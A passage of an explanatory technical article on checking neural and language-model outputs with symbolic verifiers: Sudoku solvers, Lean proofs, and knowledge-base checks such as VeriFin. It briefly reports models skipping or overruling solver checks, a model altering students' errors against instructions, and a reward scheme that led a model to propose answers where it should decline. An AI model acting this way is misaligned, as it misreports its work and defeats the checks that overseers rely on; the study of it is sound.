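Another network can catch unfamiliar inputs that the colour and shape checks miss. Both studies train one to tell traffic signs from other images, using unrelated pictures, and add the rule that every input must be a sign. With weighted rules and the ensemble, this lowered false alarms on traffic signs from 0.54% to 0.13%, and the same addition for faces lowered them from 24.8% to 8.3%. Like outlier exposure, this method requires examples of unfamiliar images, but it leaves the original classifier unchanged, so accuracy on known classes does not fall.

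### Wrong concepts that satisfy the rules

A rule check can also pass because the networks have learned the wrong concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that predict concepts from an image and use rules to derive a label from them. Such a system can learn a reasoning shortcut, which means that it assigns the wrong concepts but still fits the training labels as well as possible.

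One example is a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If the car's network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops every time it should, and its training data contain no sign of a problem. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance does not stop for pedestrians during emergencies.

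Marconato and colleagues derive a formula for the number of such solutions. Suppose the concepts are three bits and the label says whether their sum is odd. Each label fits four of the eight possible combinations. A network that learns only from labels can map each combination to any of four and still get every label right. This allows $4^8$, or 65,536, mappings, only one of which is correct. More training data cannot help, because there are only eight combinations.

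The researchers trained three kinds of system on this task and kept the models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of them had learned a shortcut. When the researchers forced the models to read each bit independently, none learned a shortcut. The same method did not prevent shortcuts on pairs of digits when the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. In that case, one system predicted the sums with an F-measure of 0.993 but the digits with an F-measure of 0.002.

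Training one model on two tasks can remove the ambiguity. For example, the digit pairs (2, 4) and (1, 5) have the same sum but different products. On a small set of digit pairs, models that learned sums and products together identified the digits with F-measures of at least 0.98.

Labeling the concepts themselves is the most direct remedy. On real driving scenes, a system trained only on labels for the correct actions had an F-measure of 0.714 for actions and 0.394 for concepts such as obstacles and traffic lights. With concept labels, the concept score rose to 0.605 and the action score fell to 0.682.

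The traffic-sign networks train on concept labels, which removes the main cause of reasoning shortcuts. But a sign's class determines its colour label. Every stop sign in the training set is labelled "red" and also has eight corners and the word "STOP", so a network can learn to predict "red" from the corners or the lettering without using colour. It would then predict "red" for a blue stop sign, and the sign would satisfy the rule. Separate networks do not prevent this, since each can learn the same association. Testing signs with the wrong colour would show whether the networks do this, but neither study reports such a test.

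### A learned check for absent objects

Engineers can also train a neural network to do the checking. *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) studies systems that find the object a user describes, such as "the person not wearing a helmet". A detector proposes 300 boxes in the image, a vision-language model processes the image and the description, and a small network selects a box. A second small network, the verifier, estimates how likely the image is to contain the object. If the estimate is too low, the system rejects every box.

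The verifier learned from descriptions paired with the wrong image. The researchers used it to check boxes produced by the vision-language model, on a test in which 30% of the descriptions were mismatched in this way. The system gave the right response, a correct box or an abstention, in 88.8% of cases, compared with 60.6% when it always answered and 84.1% when the researchers instead asked the vision-language model whether the object was present.

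The advantage disappeared on other kinds of absent object. On every public benchmark Ma and colleagues tried, the model's plain yes-or-no answer worked better than the trained verifier. They found that the verifier's signal came almost entirely from the vision-language model's internal state after processing the image and description, with little from the selected box. The verifier therefore hardly compares the box with the description, whereas a rule about colour or shape would compare them directly. When descriptions fitted an object in the image except for an edited attribute, the verifier rejected only 33% to 38% of them, while the yes-or-no answer rejected 87% to 91%.

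## Sudoku solutions and mathematical proofs checked in full

A Sudoku checker can decide whether any completed grid follows the rules, and a proof assistant can decide whether any formal proof is valid. By contrast, a test suite runs a program on only some inputs, and a knowledge base may lack the fact it needs.

### A Sudoku network with a solver behind it

The loop of proposer, verifier and solver described earlier comes from a position paper, *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, by Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026). Its rule for the output is

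$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } f(x) \text{ passes the check} \\ g(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the network and $g$ is a conventional solver that either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

Their main example of a network is AKOrN, which Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*. It represents the grid with many small rotating vectors that pull one another into or out of alignment over repeated steps. Miyato and colleagues trained it on puzzles with 31 to 42 clues. It solved all 1,000 test puzzles of the same kind and 89.5% of OOD puzzles with 17 to 34 clues. The rules of Sudoku stay the same, so this is a form of covariate shift. SATNet, an older network, fell from 98.3% to 3.2% under the same shift.

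AKOrN reached 89.5% accuracy by making 4,096 attempts at each puzzle, each running for 128 steps from a different random starting point. It returned the attempt with the lowest energy, a number that tends to be low for correct solutions. Without this selection, more steps raised accuracy only from 17% to 52%. A checking program could replace the selection by testing the attempts one by one and stopping at the first that passes. It would solve at least as many puzzles, because a correct lowest-energy attempt would also pass the check.

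### Expected time per puzzle

Kong and colleagues give a time of about 10 ms for the network and less than 1 µs for the check. Tdoku, a fast Sudoku solver, takes about 2.7 µs on a typical puzzle and 42 µs on the hardest ones. If the network is right with probability $a$, the expected time is

$$T = t_{\text{network}} + t_{\text{check}} + (1-a)\,t_{\text{solver}}$$

With $a = 0.895$ and Tdoku's typical time, this is 10 + 0.001 + 0.105 × 0.0027, or about 10.0013 ms. The last two rows of the table are for imaginary slower solvers.

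| Solver's time | Network first | Solver alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 µs | 10.001 ms | 0.0027 ms |
| 42 µs | 10.005 ms | 0.042 ms |
| 100 ms | 20.5 ms | 100 ms |
| 1 s | 115 ms | 1,000 ms |

The fallback takes almost no time, but for Sudoku, running the network first wastes time. Tdoku alone is always right and about 3,700 times faster than the network, which Kong and colleagues call the fast path. Trying the network first saves time only if the solver takes more than about 11.2 ms, which may well happen in large scheduling or routing problems. The network's 10 ms probably refers to a single attempt. At that speed, 4,096 attempts in a row would take 41 seconds, although a graphics processor can run many at once.

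### Why the system needs no OOD detector

A Sudoku check works the same way however unusual the puzzle is, so the returned answers contain no errors even on harder puzzles, where the network fails more often and the solver has more work. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee would not hold under such a shift. Without a solver, the system would abstain on the 10.5% of out-of-distribution puzzles that the network gets wrong and still return no wrong answers.

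An OOD detector placed in front of the network could save at most the 10 ms that a failed attempt takes. If the detector made the system abstain, the system would also miss correct solutions to unusual puzzles.

This holds only if the verifier checks everything the user asked for. The procedure printed in Kong and colleagues' appendix tests the rows, columns and boxes, but not whether the grid keeps the puzzle's clues. A network that returned the same valid grid for every puzzle would pass every time. To fix this, the program only has to compare each clue with the same cell in the answer. This omission does not affect the 89.5%, because Miyato and colleagues counted correct solutions to the actual puzzles.

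Other problems have requirements that are harder to check. Kong and colleagues also discuss delivery routes in which each customer accepts visits only at certain times. One neural method broke these time limits on 38.22% of routes, and a newer one that repairs its routes in up to ten steps broke them on 0.03%. A program can quickly confirm that a route meets the time limits, but this doesn't show the route is the shortest.

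### Whether a language model can check itself

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a language model cannot check its own answers, so self-checking can't replace the work of writing a verifier. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but they think this makes no difference to a language model, because the model retrieves something similar from its training text in both cases.

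The evidence comes mostly from GPT-4 and other models of that period. In graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. When it criticised and revised its own answers, the results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them. In a planning task about stacking blocks, it solved 210 of 600 problems, but only 1 of 600 after the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects.

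Kambhampati and colleagues therefore propose that the model should only suggest plans and that outside programs should check them. The combined system is sound if those programs are, but it can find a plan only if the model suggests one.

Language models can now plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Disguising the names in the tasks lowered the model's score, but it remained competitive. Its plans still need an outside check, because it failed on 115 tasks and the researchers used a separate validation program to identify the failures.

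Results in mathematics challenge the claim about self-checking more directly. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them for errors and revises them. The paper credits these rounds of checking with turning the models' abilities into rigorous proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to verify and improve its own proofs. So self-checking can help, at least with models built for it. Kong and colleagues reply that a neural judge still accepts some wrong answers, so the system cannot guarantee correct ones.

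Kong and colleagues also address the objection that a language model can call a solver when it needs one. They answer that the model may claim an answer without calling the solver, translate the problem incorrectly, or ignore the solver's result. They want the surrounding program to check every output, so that the model cannot skip or overrule the check. Checking every output prevents skipped calls and ignored results, but not grounding errors in the translation.

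### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. It defines addition of natural numbers by two rules:

$$n + 0 = n, \qquad n + (m+1) = (n+m) + 1$$

The statement 0 + n = n is not one of the rules, so it needs a proof. For n = 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. Suppose 0 + m = m for some natural number m. The second rule gives 0 + (m + 1) = (0 + m) + 1, which equals m + 1 because 0 + m = m. By induction, the statement holds for every natural number.

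Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that each of these steps follows from a definition, a logical rule or an earlier theorem. If the proof used the first rule to replace 0 + m with m, the kernel would reject it, because that rule only covers a zero on the right. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or a neural network wrote the proof, and regardless of how many wrong attempts came first.

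The guarantee assumes that the kernel has no bugs and that Lean's axioms are consistent. Lean also lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continues with a warning, so an automated system has to reject any proof that depends on this placeholder.

### AlphaProof and problems without a proof

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for Lean proofs with a neural network. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, to supply enough training problems, a language model based on Gemini translated about 1 million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove statements of this kind and learned from the attempts, while Lean checked which ones succeeded. For a hard new problem, it can also generate many variants and train on those before retrying the original.

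At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems. Their score was one point below the gold-medal cutoff, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). They had no proof for the other two problems and therefore no answer.

When a search for a proof fails, the statement may be false, or it may have a proof that the system didn't find. Lean can check whether a given proof is valid, but no program can decide whether every mathematical statement is true, so theorem proving has no equivalent of the Sudoku solver to fall back on. Kong and colleagues' figures reflect this difference. Their Sudoku system reaches 100%, but their example from theorem proving, BFS-Prover-V2, reaches 95.08% on a standard set of competition problems and returns nothing for the rest.

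Newer systems find proofs much more often. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two of them solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a hard contest for university students, and that some have formalised solutions to open research problems. However, formal proofs can take a lot of computation. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) mentions a system that uses hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens on an average Putnam problem. The paper recommends informal checking by language models as a compromise that takes less computation, but acknowledges that this doesn't ensure complete accuracy.

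### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check whether that statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that $x^2 < x$ for every number between 0 and 1, and a language model translates this as

```lean
theorem square_smaller (x : ℕ) (h₀ : 0 < x) (h₁ : x < 1) : x ^ 2 < x
```

The symbol ℕ makes $x$ a natural number instead of a real one. No natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no value of $x$ meets the theorem's conditions, and Lean accepts a short proof. It would also accept a proof that $x^2 > x$ under the same conditions, although this is false for every real number in that range.

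*Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports a faulty translation that most of the human reviewers had accepted before a check in Lean exposed the mistake. The translation described an infinite sum with Lean's term "HasSum". For real numbers, this term requires the series to converge absolutely, meaning that it still converges when every term is made positive. The original theorem did not require this, so the formal version leaves out series such as 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges only because its terms alternate in sign.

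In that audit, a majority of reviewers judged 47 of 59 translated statements (80%) faithful. A translated statement can be unfaithful even if it has been proved. *FormalEvolve* (2026) describes a manual audit of 161 statements that three translation methods had produced and a prover had proved. The audit found severe mismatches in 33 of them, about one in five.

The translation error rate is also higher when the original mathematics is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). A common cause was that the language model corrected the student's mistake, such as a forgotten transpose in a product of matrices, despite instructions to preserve errors.

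In a much smaller review, *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found flaws in three of seven translations that had counted as successful. One had "sorry" inside its central definition, and another stated only one direction of an equivalence.

Programs can catch some of these errors. If a question has exactly one right answer and Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this test on statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol and flagged 1.8% of the problems. In a second experiment with other translators, it flagged 5.4% of the statements. Of the 225 statements flagged across its experiments, two judges both called 187 unfaithful and 17 faithful. Both judges changed their verdict on all 17 after learning that Lean had accepted proofs of two different answers.

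*FaithformBench* (2026) uses a related test, which makes a valid step false and then translates it. If a prover can still prove the translated statement, the translation almost certainly failed to preserve the error. Both tests give only a lower limit on the number of mistranslations, because a mistranslation can also produce a statement that nobody manages to prove.

Formal proofs reduce how much a reader has to check in research that mathematicians have not yet reviewed. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Someone has to check the whole argument for those results, but if a result has a complete Lean proof, a reader can concentrate on the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

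### Verifiers written by a language model

People wrote the Sudoku checker and Lean's kernel, and each covers a whole class of problems. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) needed a different verifier for each problem, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them.

The task is to disprove false statements. The researchers took 6,748 theorems from undergraduate mathematics and removed one condition at a time. For example, removing "greater than 2" from "every prime greater than 2 is odd" leaves the false claim that every prime is odd, and 2 is a counterexample. The verifier is a short Python program that tests whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions but not the conclusion. After filtering, they had 4,707 statements with working verifiers.

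They also used the verifiers to train a small language model under two different rewards. The first gave 0.35 points to a proposal that met the remaining conditions but didn't break the conclusion, and −0.20 to the answer "NONE". The second gave a point only for breaking the conclusion, and zero for both of these responses. The two resulting models found counterexamples about equally often. But when tested on true theorems, which have no counterexample, the model trained with partial credit classified 33% as true, compared with 66% for the other. Partial credit had taught it to propose something even when it should have declined.

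To test the verifiers, one of the researchers reviewed 177 of their decisions. Of 101 accepted counterexamples, 99 were valid, so the selective risk was 2.0%. The verifiers were also right to reject 74 of the 76 answers they rejected. With a sample this small, the true error rate among accepted answers could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 7%. The verifiers also use shortcuts, such as testing a finite number of cases, that do not settle every question in theory. They are therefore not sound in the way a Sudoku checker is, although they rarely made mistakes on these answers.

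One of the two false accepts met the remaining conditions but did not violate the conclusion, and the other described an invalid mathematical object. Zouak and colleagues say they traced none of the errors to an incorrect verifier. That is hard to reconcile with the first case, since the verifier is mainly meant to test whether the conclusion fails.

The two false rejects had other causes. In one, the instructions specified "Matrix", but the program required "sympy.Matrix". In the other, the statement was still true after the researchers removed a condition. The model correctly answered "NONE", but the verifier could only accept a counterexample.

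## Language-model claims checked against a knowledge base

A program that checks a language model's claims against a knowledge base cannot confirm or refute a claim when the base lacks the relevant fact. It also has to match the claim's words to entries in the base, and a wrong match can make a false claim look supported.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a program that checks numerical answers about company accounts. The program's knowledge base is the accounts that public companies in the United States file in XBRL, a format that tags each number with its meaning, period and unit.

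### One claim, step by step

Suppose someone asks a language model for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. Hall and colleagues removed the total from the income statement, so the model has to add research and development costs ($34,550 million) to selling, general and administrative costs ($27,601 million). VeriFin then checks the model's answer.

1. It selects evidence, searching only Apple's own filing so that another company's figures cannot slip in.
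2. A language model drafts a plan that names the quantity, year, unit, inputs and formula.
3. VeriFin looks for the XBRL tag that matches each input. It first tries the filing's own list of which items add up to which totals, then a hand-made registry of 126 financial concepts, and finally a comparison of the words in the labels. The period and unit must match too, and the value comes from the filing, not from the language model.
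4. It looks for a source for the formula. This can be the question itself, the filing's list of totals, the registry or a definition in the filing's text.
5. It compares its own result with the answer.

For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, formula $f$ and claimed value $v$, the answer passes if

$$\left|f(x_1, \dots, x_n) - v\right| \le \tau$$

The tolerance $\tau$ is half a unit in the last reported digit, or $0.5 million here. VeriFin adds 34,550 and 27,601 to get 62,151, so it accepts an answer of $62,151 million and rejects $57,467 million, the total for 2024. It abstains if it cannot find a tag for one of the inputs or a clear source for the formula.

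The comparison runs in Z3, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Subtraction would give the same result here, but Z3 also lists the constraints that conflict, which can help a model correct its answer. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received this list, it corrected 40.5% of its rejected XBRLFiling answers at the first attempt, compared with 23.1% after a plain request to try again. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of answers. Repeated attempts also give wrong answers more chances to pass, which matters more for generated code.

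### What VeriFin accepted and rejected

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six language models to three sets of questions. They built the largest set, XBRLFiling, from the annual reports of 28 US companies, and selected the other questions from two existing benchmarks, FinanceBench and TAT-DQA. VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations of model and question set.

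The table shows three of the models. The number of wrong answers rejected can be calculated from the other published figures. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted answers that are right.

| Questions | Answers from | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected | No verdict | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600) | Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 231 | 2 | 98.8–100% |
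| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 92 | 7 | 99.2–100% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 3 | 0 | 99.3–100% |
| FinanceBench (67) | Qwen3-30B | 24 | 8 | 20 | 15 | 85.8–100% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 9 | 17 | 13 | 87.7–100% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 34 | 6 | 5 | 20 | 89.7–100% |
| TAT-DQA (403) | Qwen3-30B | 196 | 73 | 52 | 82 | 98.1–100% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 244 | 55 | 24 | 80 | 98.5–100% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 282 | 28 | 13 | 80 | 98.7–100% |

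(The row for GPT-5.5 on FinanceBench adds up to 65, apparently because the scoring left out two answers whose correctness was unresolved.)

For the Qwen3-30B answers on XBRLFiling, VeriFin accepted 304 right answers and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 right answers and 87 wrong ones. With GPT-5.5 on TAT-DQA, the judge accepted nearly everything, including about 370 right answers and 31 wrong ones. VeriFin accepted none of the wrong answers but only 282 of the right ones. It rejected just 13 wrong answers, so it must have abstained on at least 18 others. Abstention therefore prevented more errors here than rejection did.

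VeriFin often rejected correct answers, including 73 of the 108 that Qwen2.5-7B gave on XBRLFiling. Its overall accuracy in that test was still 87.6%, because most of its decisions were correct rejections of wrong answers. Hall and colleagues found that the causes of false rejects included checking a correct answer for 2025 against figures for 2026, confusing the value of property before and after depreciation, and using minus signs inconsistently. Some false rejects arose only because the test's scoring and VeriFin's check used different criteria.

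The tests also favour VeriFin in some ways. XBRLFiling's questions and reference answers come from the filings' lists of totals, which VeriFin also uses to find formulas. VeriFin abstained on less than 3% of these questions for every model, compared with 18% to 51% on the other two sets. Nineteen of the 59 financial measures in its registry are there specifically for FinanceBench, and the tests included only TAT-DQA questions with a matching XBRL filing. VeriFin would probably abstain more often on questions about private companies or newly invented measures.

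### What zero false accepts can show

A verifier that accepts none of $n$ wrong answers may still accept some wrong answers in the long run. The binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use for a classifier's errors also applies to a verifier's false-accept rate $r$. With no false accepts in $n$ independent cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the highest rate that the data leave plausible is

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

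For the 92 wrong answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 on XBRLFiling, this is about 3.2%. For the three wrong answers from GPT-5.5, the exact formula gives 63%, so that test provides almost no evidence of how well VeriFin catches errors.

The published interval for GPT-5.5, 99.3% to 100%, looks much more reassuring because it is calculated from the 560 accepted answers rather than the wrong ones. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the 600 questions correctly, so a program that accepted every answer would have been right 99.5% of the time.

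Pooling the six models gives 1,375 rejected wrong answers on XBRLFiling, which would lower the limit to about 0.2%, but the cases are not independent. All six models answered the same 600 questions, so if VeriFin misreads a question, the mistake can affect its check of all six answers.

VeriFin's design is a better reason to expect few false accepts. It computes its own figure without using the answer, so a wrong answer passes only if VeriFin's figure is also wrong and the two agree within the tolerance. Unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same number. But a badly worded question could lead both the answering model and the planning model to use the 2024 column, and both would get 57,467. The false rejects show that VeriFin sometimes uses the wrong year.

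### Claims that the base neither supports nor contradicts

When a knowledge base lacks the relevant facts, the outcome depends on the rule for accepting claims. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, define two. The closed-world rule accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it. The open-world rule rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. For a knowledge base $K$ and a claim $c$:

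$$\text{closed world: accept } c \iff K \models c \qquad\qquad \text{open world: reject } c \iff K \models \lnot c$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the statement on the right follows from $K$. (The closed-world assumption about a classifier's inputs is a different idea.)

Suppose a system checks 1,000 claims, of which 80% are true. The base supports 70% of the true claims and contradicts half of the false ones:

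| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 560 | 0 |
| Contradicted | 0 | 100 |
| Neither | 240 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 |

The closed-world rule accepts 560 of the 1,000 claims, all of them true. The open-world rule accepts the 900 claims that the knowledge base does not contradict, and 800 of these (89%) are true. The closed-world rule rejects 240 true claims and 100 false ones that the open-world rule accepts.

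These figures assume that every entry in the knowledge base is correct and current, and that the program makes no mistakes in translating claims or reasoning about them. If outdated entries supported 5% of the false claims, the closed-world rule would accept 570 claims, 98.2% of them true.

The difference grows when the subject is unfamiliar. Suppose the next 1,000 claims concern a new industry, and the base supports only 10% of the true claims and contradicts 5% of the false ones. The closed-world rule accepts 80 claims, all true. The open-world rule accepts 990, of which 81% are true, which is hardly better than accepting every claim. A system that uses the closed-world rule will abstain on most unfamiliar subjects without an OOD detector, as long as it detects that the base has no matching entry.

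VeriFin uses the closed-world rule to accept answers, but it also distinguishes contradicted answers from those it cannot check. Other fact-checking programs often treat a lack of supporting facts as evidence that a claim is false, according to *SoK*, a survey of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026). In the example, 240 of the 340 claims that the knowledge base neither supports nor contradicts are true, so labelling them all false would be wrong for 71% of them.

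A correct entry can also become outdated. Many knowledge bases store facts as triples, such as (Jane Smith, chief executive of, Acme), with no dates. If Smith resigned last month, the base still supports the false claim that she runs the company. If it also has a rule that a company has only one chief executive, it contradicts the true claim about her successor. XBRL tags prevent this error by including the period, but a company may later correct figures it has filed. Kekatos and colleagues found no accepted way to represent the period that an ordinary sentence such as "unemployment is falling" refers to.

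Missing evidence can lead a system to accept a false claim as well as to abstain. If a knowledge base contains three reports on a drug that mention no serious side effects but is missing a fourth report that does mention them, the system may accept the claim that the drug has none. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that a system should state which sources it searched and up to what date, since nobody can guarantee that it searched the whole web.

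### Checking only the most prominent part

A claim can have several parts, and the closed-world rule requires support for all of them. Someone might claim that Apple spent $34.6 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, and that this spending grew more slowly than its selling and administrative costs. The amount is right and easy to find, but the comparison is false, because research and development spending rose by 10% from the year before and selling and administrative costs rose by 6%. A verifier has to combine four numbers to discover this.

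Liu and colleagues tested whether language models check these less prominent parts when verifying claims. Starting from claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts, they used GPT-5-mini to create about 200 false claims of this kind for each source. People removed any that were ambiguous or accidentally true. The table shows results for charts, the hardest source for most models. An ordinary false claim has one prominent error, such as a changed number.

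| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected | False claims with a supported main part rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.4% | 84.5% | 73.4% |
| o4-mini | 78.9% | 87.8% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

All eight commercial models in the study did worse on the new claims from all three sources. GPT-5.4 dropped by only 2 to 5 percentage points, but on charts both it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected nearly half of the true claims, which partly explains why they look strict.

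Liu and colleagues conclude that the models check the most prominent part and stop. The lower scores do not prove this, because a verifier that checked every part would also make more mistakes on hard comparisons. In a further experiment, giving the models a list of the relevant individual facts did not consistently help, but adding statements that connected those facts did. The models therefore seem to have more trouble combining facts than finding them.

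Better instructions did not solve this problem. When told to apply the closed-world rule, or to list the parts of each claim and check them separately, Gemini 3.0 Flash rejected more false claims but also more true ones. Training a small model on such claims had a similar effect. VeriFin avoids this weakness for arithmetic because its solver checks every constraint it receives, but the solver cannot check any part of the question that the planning model leaves out.

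### Valid deductions from a misread source

Some systems go further and let a language model translate a text into facts and rules, from which a separate program derives the answer. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, prove a soundness theorem for such a system. It relies on two checkers. The source checker decides whether the text supports each proposed fact or rule, and the proof checker decides whether each step of the derivation is valid. The theorem assumes that neither checker ever passes something it should reject. For a source text $S$, admitted facts and rules $A$, and an answer $q$, the argument is

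$$S \models A \quad\text{and}\quad A \vdash q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S \models q$$

where $A \vdash q$ means that the program can derive $q$ from $A$. The proof checker takes care of $A \vdash q$, which is a mechanical task. In the tests on ordinary text, whether $S \models A$ holds depends at least partly on a language model's reading, and the paper acknowledges that it has not established the theorem's assumption for these source checks.

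Suppose a confidentiality agreement allows a company to share documents with "employees who have signed this agreement". The language model writes this as "the company may share documents with employees", and the source checker does not detect the missing condition. The program then derives that a new employee who has not signed may see the documents, which is wrong even though every step is valid. Kekatos and colleagues call such a result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because readers are less likely to question it.

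CPUNeSy prevents the language model from writing the desired conclusion into the premises. The model may propose only basic facts from a fixed list of types, and the program must derive each conclusion through a rule. This holds whatever the model proposes, but the basic facts can still be wrong.

The researchers measured the remaining errors on ContractNLI, a set of questions about contracts. The language model read each contract twice, and the system withheld the answer if the two readings led to different results. With the model DeepSeek, both readings led to the same wrong answer in 252 cases. A language model then rechecked the facts behind each answer against the source, which removed 63 of these wrong answers and 51 right ones. With another model, Seed, the recheck removed 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 right ones. The system's final answers were wrong 11% of the time with DeepSeek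 and 12% with Seed.

Rechecking is weak here because the checker can misread the text in the same way as the reader. A medical test in the same study has a similar gap, since the program checks each value's type and unit but would accept a blood test result from the wrong date.

Having a program do the deduction still helps when the readings are good. On 240 legal questions that need two to four steps, a solver with a single reading was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the best method that used only a language model. CPUNeSy's full procedure answered 233 of the questions, all correctly, and scored 97.1% with abstentions counted as errors. Its true error rate on the questions it answers could still plausibly be as high as about 1.3%. With DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, whose two readings often contained the same mistakes, CPUNeSy scored 7.9 points lower than the better method using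 the same model alone.

### An unfamiliar name matched to a familiar entry

The closed-world rule keeps out unfamiliar subjects only if the program notices that they are missing from the base. Suppose a user asks when Halden Robotics, a new company, was founded. The knowledge base has no entry for it, but it does contain Halden Robotic Systems, founded in 1987. The language model confuses the two companies and answers "1987". The program that translates the answer looks for the closest name in the base and makes the same mistake:

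| | Company | Founded |
|---|---|---|
| Claim as the user reads it | Halden Robotics | 1987 |
| Claim after translation | Halden Robotic Systems | 1987 |
| Entry in the base | Halden Robotic Systems | 1987 |

A check against a knowledge base can pass when the language model and the lookup both confuse one company with another that has a similar name. The entry and the comparison are correct, but the answer is about the wrong company. Unlike unrelated mistakes, these two are likely to agree because the similar name causes both.

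A program that always returns the nearest entry will find a match for any name, just as an ordinary classifier assigns the truck a class. It needs to be able to return "none of these", so matching names is a form of open-set recognition. Strictly limiting how far names may differ would prevent the Halden error but would also reject harmless variations, such as an abbreviated company name.

Official identifiers avoid much of the problem. VeriFin searches only the filing with the right document identifier, so it should not confuse two companies once it has the right filing, but it can still confuse two items within it. Its last method for finding a tag accepts one whose label contains all the words in the row's label, and prefers the one with the fewest extra words. An unusual item could therefore match a more familiar one. VeriFin guards against this by checking whether the tagged value is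 plausible given the number the language model extracted from the text.

VeriFin makes no such comparison for tags found through the registry. Hall and colleagues give the example of using a company's total profit where the formula requires net income. The two figures can differ when outside investors own part of a subsidiary. They expect the solver to expose the mismatch. It will do so if the answer used net income, but VeriFin will then reject a correct answer. If the answer also used total profit, the figures agree and the constraints hold, so the solver misses the error.

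In *Eidoku*, Miya (2025) proposes a check that rejects a statement if the things it mentions have no connection in a graph built from the preceding text. He acknowledges that programs make mistakes when building such graphs, but argues that they usually leave out connections, which causes false rejections rather than false acceptances. Mistakenly matching a new name to an old entry adds a connection that should not exist, so it can cause a false acceptance.

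Exact comparison is safest for structured items such as dates and serial numbers. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a system that uses it for reports on damaged medical devices. The system accepts a date in a different format but flags a device number that does not match the source exactly. For free text, it measures similarity of meaning. It detected over 83% of the false structured items and 72% of the invented statements in free text. Some false structured items got through despite the exact comparison, perhaps because the program did not recognise them as something to compare.

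### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, sells such a check to companies that use language models. A customer supplies documents such as a refund policy or staff handbook, and the service turns them into logical rules. It then translates a chatbot's response into the same form and tests it against the rules.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) gives an accuracy of "up to 99%" at detecting correct responses, and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. This is the company's own figure, and "up to" makes it a best case. It also doesn't show how often the checks accept wrong responses. If 500 of 10,000 responses are wrong, 99% overall accuracy allows 100 mistakes. If all 100 were false accepts, a fifth of the wrong responses would pass.

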